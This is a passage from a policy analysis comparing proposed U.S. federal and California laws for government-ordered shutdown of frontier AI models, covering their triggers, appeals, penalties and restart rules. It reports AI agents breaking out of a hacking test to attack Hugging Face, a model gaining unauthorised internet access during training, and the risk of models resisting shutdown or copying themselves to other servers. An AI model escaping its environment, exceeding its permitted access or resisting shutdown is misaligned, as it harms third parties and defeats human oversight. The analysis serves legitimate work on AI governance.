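If the Secretary ordered a shutdown at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the company would have until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the system would stay off in the meantime. If the company filed on Wednesday, the Secretary would have until 8 March to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington until 30 April. But the bill has no rule on restarting, so even if the company repaired the fault in a week, the department would not have to test the repair or lift the order.

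Penalties under the bill reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that defied an order for ten days could owe $200 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The bill also exempts any "technical defect" that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This exception is probably meant for minor faults, but a company whose shutdown control failed in an emergency could try to use it.

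### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) combines an emergency power with a national version of the state laws. The bill, H.R. 9925, is from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It sets three levels of duty based on a developer's computing power, revenue and spending.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
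| Frontier | Has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Reports on its models and on incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Also publishes and follows a framework, and hires an outside compliance auditor every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Also hires a licensed organisation to assess whether its protections are adequate |

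*Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that about five companies would be in the top group.

The framework must cover nine subjects that closely follow SB 53, but shutdown conditions are not among them. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, and could probably require clearer incident-response plans and perhaps conditions for stopping a model.

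The bill handles changes better than SB 53 does. It defines a material modification as a significant change to the framework, including a change in how the developer assesses or manages catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary would set more detailed criteria. Raising a shutdown threshold would almost certainly count. The developer would have to publish its reasons within 30 days but could put the change into effect first. The bill also treats a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as adding a feature or releasing weights, as a modification of the model if the change calls for a new risk assessment. SB 53 may not cover adding a new tool to an existing model.

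The licensed organisations would judge whether a developer's protections were strong enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent reviewers could easily disagree about this, because there is no accepted way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass death. The licensing rules give reviewers a reason to be frank. An organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short of the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

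According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the emergency power in Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew an order only with a new finding. The company would get a fast hearing where the government would have to prove its case, and the Secretary would have to withdraw the order once the risk had passed. Each day of violation could cost $10 million, and wilful violation would be a crime.

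The trigger is looser than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or huge property damage. On a literal reading, the risk must be present now, but the disaster could be a year away. A court might read the clause more strictly.

In its commentary, the Canary Institute identifies weaknesses in how the Secretary would learn of a danger. Only the organisations that assess the very large developers would have to refer an emergency to the department, within 72 hours. Incident reports for other developers would go to the Under Secretary, who would have no duty to pass them on. The bill provides no money and no subpoena power, so Commerce could stop a model but could not demand the records it would need to decide whether to do so. H.R.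 9917, by contrast, would let Homeland Security compel documents and testimony.

The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as introduced. The FRONTIER Act would make Commerce's power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk. H.R. 9917 would give a similar power to Homeland Security.

### California's report

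On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to require a kill switch. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described this as a change of position, because two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which included such a requirement. The Government Operations Agency published its recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November, after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the main recommendations are that the state set baseline safety standards and that companies develop verified "risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models.

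The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* ("California moves to take the AI off switch from companies") that developers would prepare the protocols with their cloud providers. The protocols would cover halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would test them regularly, partly to make sure a model could not resist shutdown or copy its components to other servers.

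Large developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency. This is the report's most useful recommendation. SB 1047 would have required developers to have this ability but not to demonstrate it, and outside reviewers have so far paid little attention to shutdown drills. A demonstration could reveal a forgotten copy of the model or an engineer without the right permissions before an emergency.

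The developer would have the first duty to contain a problem. The state could order a shutdown if the developer could not or would not act on a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure and treat a complete shutdown as a last resort. An order would stay in force while a court reviewed it.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists supporting measures. Companies would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Newsom had already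 signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two California bills on auditors, and told agencies to implement them faster.

The report also proposes letting the government limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, which could halt a line of research before it produced a dangerous model. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their research. That figure would help officials see where automated research was growing, but not when it had become dangerous. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its own threshold for automated research, which suggests that a legal cap would be hard to define.

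### Judges, officials and the length of an order

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to obtain a court order before stopping a model. The power would cover three kinds of threat, and only when the threat could cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the same figures.

A judge independent of the department seeking the order would therefore examine the evidence before the company lost the use of its product. This would cause some delay, although American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the government's task harder, since it could be the company in court. That is a reason to read the draft carefully, but it doesn't weaken the argument for an independent decision.

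The other three proposals put the official's decision first.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Grave danger that the company can't or won't contain |
| Standard of evidence | The Secretary's determination, with no stated standard | A written finding; the government must prove its case at a hearing | The state's judgement, which a court can review |
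| Decision-maker | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of Commerce | State officials |
| Scope | Operation and user access; no mention of training | Development, deployment and internal use | Training, agents and access, using the least restrictive measure |
| Appeal | To the same Secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | Expedited hearing | To a court, while the order stays in force |
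| Restart | No rule | When the risk has passed, or when the order expires without renewal | If a court overturns the order; no agreed list of repairs |

The FRONTIER Act has the best rule on ending an order because it makes the government justify each extension. But because orders expire, a model could come back into use on day 91 with its fault unrepaired if officials missed the deadline. The grounding of the 737 MAX had a list of corrections and no end date. A better shutdown law would require both a fixed date by which the government must justify the order and a written list of what the developer must fix.

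### How the July breach would have fared

H.R. 9917 might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that helped prompt it. An incident counts under the bill only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke out. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this problem and adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas OpenAI had not released the main model involved.

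The unreleased model is probably the smaller obstacle. Under the bill, a company is covered only if it offers a system to others, but a covered system is defined only by the cost of its computing power. OpenAI would qualify through its commercial models, so an unreleased model that cost more than $100 million to develop could also be covered. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, was already on the market.

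The exclusion for testing is more serious. The department could argue that the test effectively ended when the agents reached another company's computers, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment" and OpenAI had lost control of its test environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI described the incident as part of an internal evaluation. One more sentence in the bill would settle this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system acts outside the environment its testers intended.

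In OpenAI's smaller incident of 20 September, a research model gained internet access during a training run. The bill could more easily cover this incident, because training is not obviously a form of testing.

The July breach would easily have qualified for reporting under the FRONTIER Act, but it would have been hard to use as grounds for an order. The bill counts loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. In its commentary, the Canary Institute interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, with a report due within 72 hours. If that is right, OpenAI might have owed a report in late May, when a team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. That report would have given the government a warning about six weeks before the attack.

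To issue an order, the Secretary would have needed to find a risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Published accounts of the breach describe break-ins and stolen access, not harm on that scale. The Secretary could have argued that hundreds of agents attacking a company that supplies models to much of the industry might do a billion dollars of damage if they continued. OpenAI could have replied that the activity had wound down on its own. Anthropic's draft uses the same figures, so under it the Commerce Department would have faced a similar dispute before a judge.

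California's proposed power would probably not have applied either. It covers major cyberattacks, but OpenAI was already shutting down the models by 20 July, the day it discovered that they were responsible. Before that day, neither the company nor the state knew that OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, so the company had not refused to act.

Under any of these proposals, a government order would therefore have come too late to prevent the break-in, unless earlier reports had led officials to intervene. The duties that apply before and after an order look more useful for an incident like this. A California-style demonstration might have shown in advance that OpenAI lacked a complete list of running copies. Verification by Homeland Security might have found the last copy sooner than the company's staff did.

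### Who should hold the switch

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, argues that AI companies should control the shutdown switch. There are good practical reasons for this. A company's engineers can see what its systems are doing and act in minutes, while an official may first learn of the problem from a report days later. Officials may also misunderstand what they are ordering and have the wrong component stopped.

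The July breach weakens this case. OpenAI's staff had the information and the controls on 27 June, but they let the test continue. A company also has a financial reason to interpret an ambiguous alert as harmless, and it suffers only part of the harm if it is wrong. Lieu, quoted in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), replies that the federal government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, similarly promised, in a written statement quoted by CalMatters, to move quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

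The two sides disagree mainly about the rare case in which officials think a model must be stopped and the company does not. Under every proposal, the company's own staff would operate the controls, and California's would let the state intervene only after the company had failed to do so. Kennedy's position would leave the final decision in a dispute to the company, which is hard to defend if the danger falls mainly on other people.

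Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in Lawfare, that it remains dangerously unclear who would order an AI shutdown, what would be shut off, and when that would be justified. They also acknowledge public pressure for action, citing a September poll in which half of American adults said that AI development should be paused.

Their complaint about who decides applies better to the proposals as a group than to any one of them, because each federal bill names a single secretary but the bills name different ones. H.R. 9917 does leave unclear what an order would shut off, because it doesn't define "shut down". A commercial product may combine several models with software from other firms, so an order to shut down "the system" could mean stopping one model or the whole product. The FRONTIER Act at least distinguishes between development,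 deployment and internal use.

The hardest question is when a shutdown is justified. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk managers, observes that California's "emergency" is a standard of judgement, not a measurement. Most of the federal triggers are also standards of judgement. An exact threshold would be easier to check, but it would fail in an unforeseen emergency, when the power is most needed. The FRONTIER Act's requirement for a written finding is a reasonable compromise because it lets the Secretary respond to an unexpected danger while creating a dated statement of the evidence that a court can examine.

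A vague power is also easier to abuse. An administration could threaten to shut down a company that had criticised it, or spare one that had supported it. H.R. 9917 requires a report to Congress after each order, which would expose some abuses, but only after the model had stopped. The bill also sends the first appeal to the official who gave the order. The FRONTIER Act grants the power only to Commerce. In its commentary, the Canary Institute guesses that Congress wanted to take some control back from the rest of the executive branch, and perhaps to keep the power away from the Defense Department.

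Under the current president, failure to order a needed shutdown may be more likely than a wrongful order. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged it to police itself. Neither federal bill would require a secretary to issue an order. A separate state power would provide a second chance to act, but it would also add another official who might act wrongly.

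### Customers and copies

A shutdown order also affects people who did nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that H.R. 9917 was raising concerns about continuity for business users. For example, a bank that uses a suspended model to screen payments might have to delay them or let more fraud through.

The sponsors respond that an order need not be a full shutdown. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill is meant to ensure that developers of AI systems can "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". Homeland Security could order a company to suspend one account or pattern of use without affecting a bank that uses the same model. When writing its rules, the department would also have to consider backups and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. California's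 least-restrictive-measure rule would go further by limiting the order itself.

These are good answers when a problem is confined to a few users or one capability. They help less when the model itself is dangerous, since the bank loses its service whatever the order is called. H.R. 9917 would entitle the bank to notice only "to the extent practicable". It would not require the developer to have a fallback ready unless the department's rules required one, and only the developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider the order.

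Copies outside the developer's control are harder to shut down. H.R. 9917 covers companies that offer a system through an API or a similar service, so it might not cover a company that only publishes weights for download. A company that did both could obey an order by switching off its own service while the downloaded copies kept running. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are difficult to disable. Involving cloud providers would help with copies on rented machines, but only if the providers could identify those copies and were subject to the order.

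The law can do more before a model's weights have been copied. Officials could in principle use the FRONTIER Act's power over deployment to block the publication of a dangerous model's weights, and the bill's definition of a substantial modification includes a release of weights that calls for a new risk assessment. H.R. 9917 treats a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, so officials could issue an order before the system had copied itself elsewhere. In either case, they would need to learn of the danger quickly, and a 15-day reporting period is far too long.

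### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. He called it "a common sense idea" that Congress could enact in the weeks after the election. If the session ended first, a member would have to introduce the bill again.

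The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were reconsidering its effect on state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law, and would probably block California's plans for 48-hour reports and mandatory audits. A state shutdown power might survive because it does not clearly fall under any of those three subjects.

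On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that the bill text had not been released. Bureau of AI describes other changes in the outline, including penalties over near misses and guaranteed access inside companies for the licensed reviewers. Also on 19 November, three other House members released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

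Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found interest in AI legislation in both parties but considered the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

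Lau and colleagues thought the states might move faster. California's legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Becerra was due to take office in January. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, welcomed the report's contribution on independent evaluation. His statement, as CalMatters quoted it, did not mention the shutdown power.
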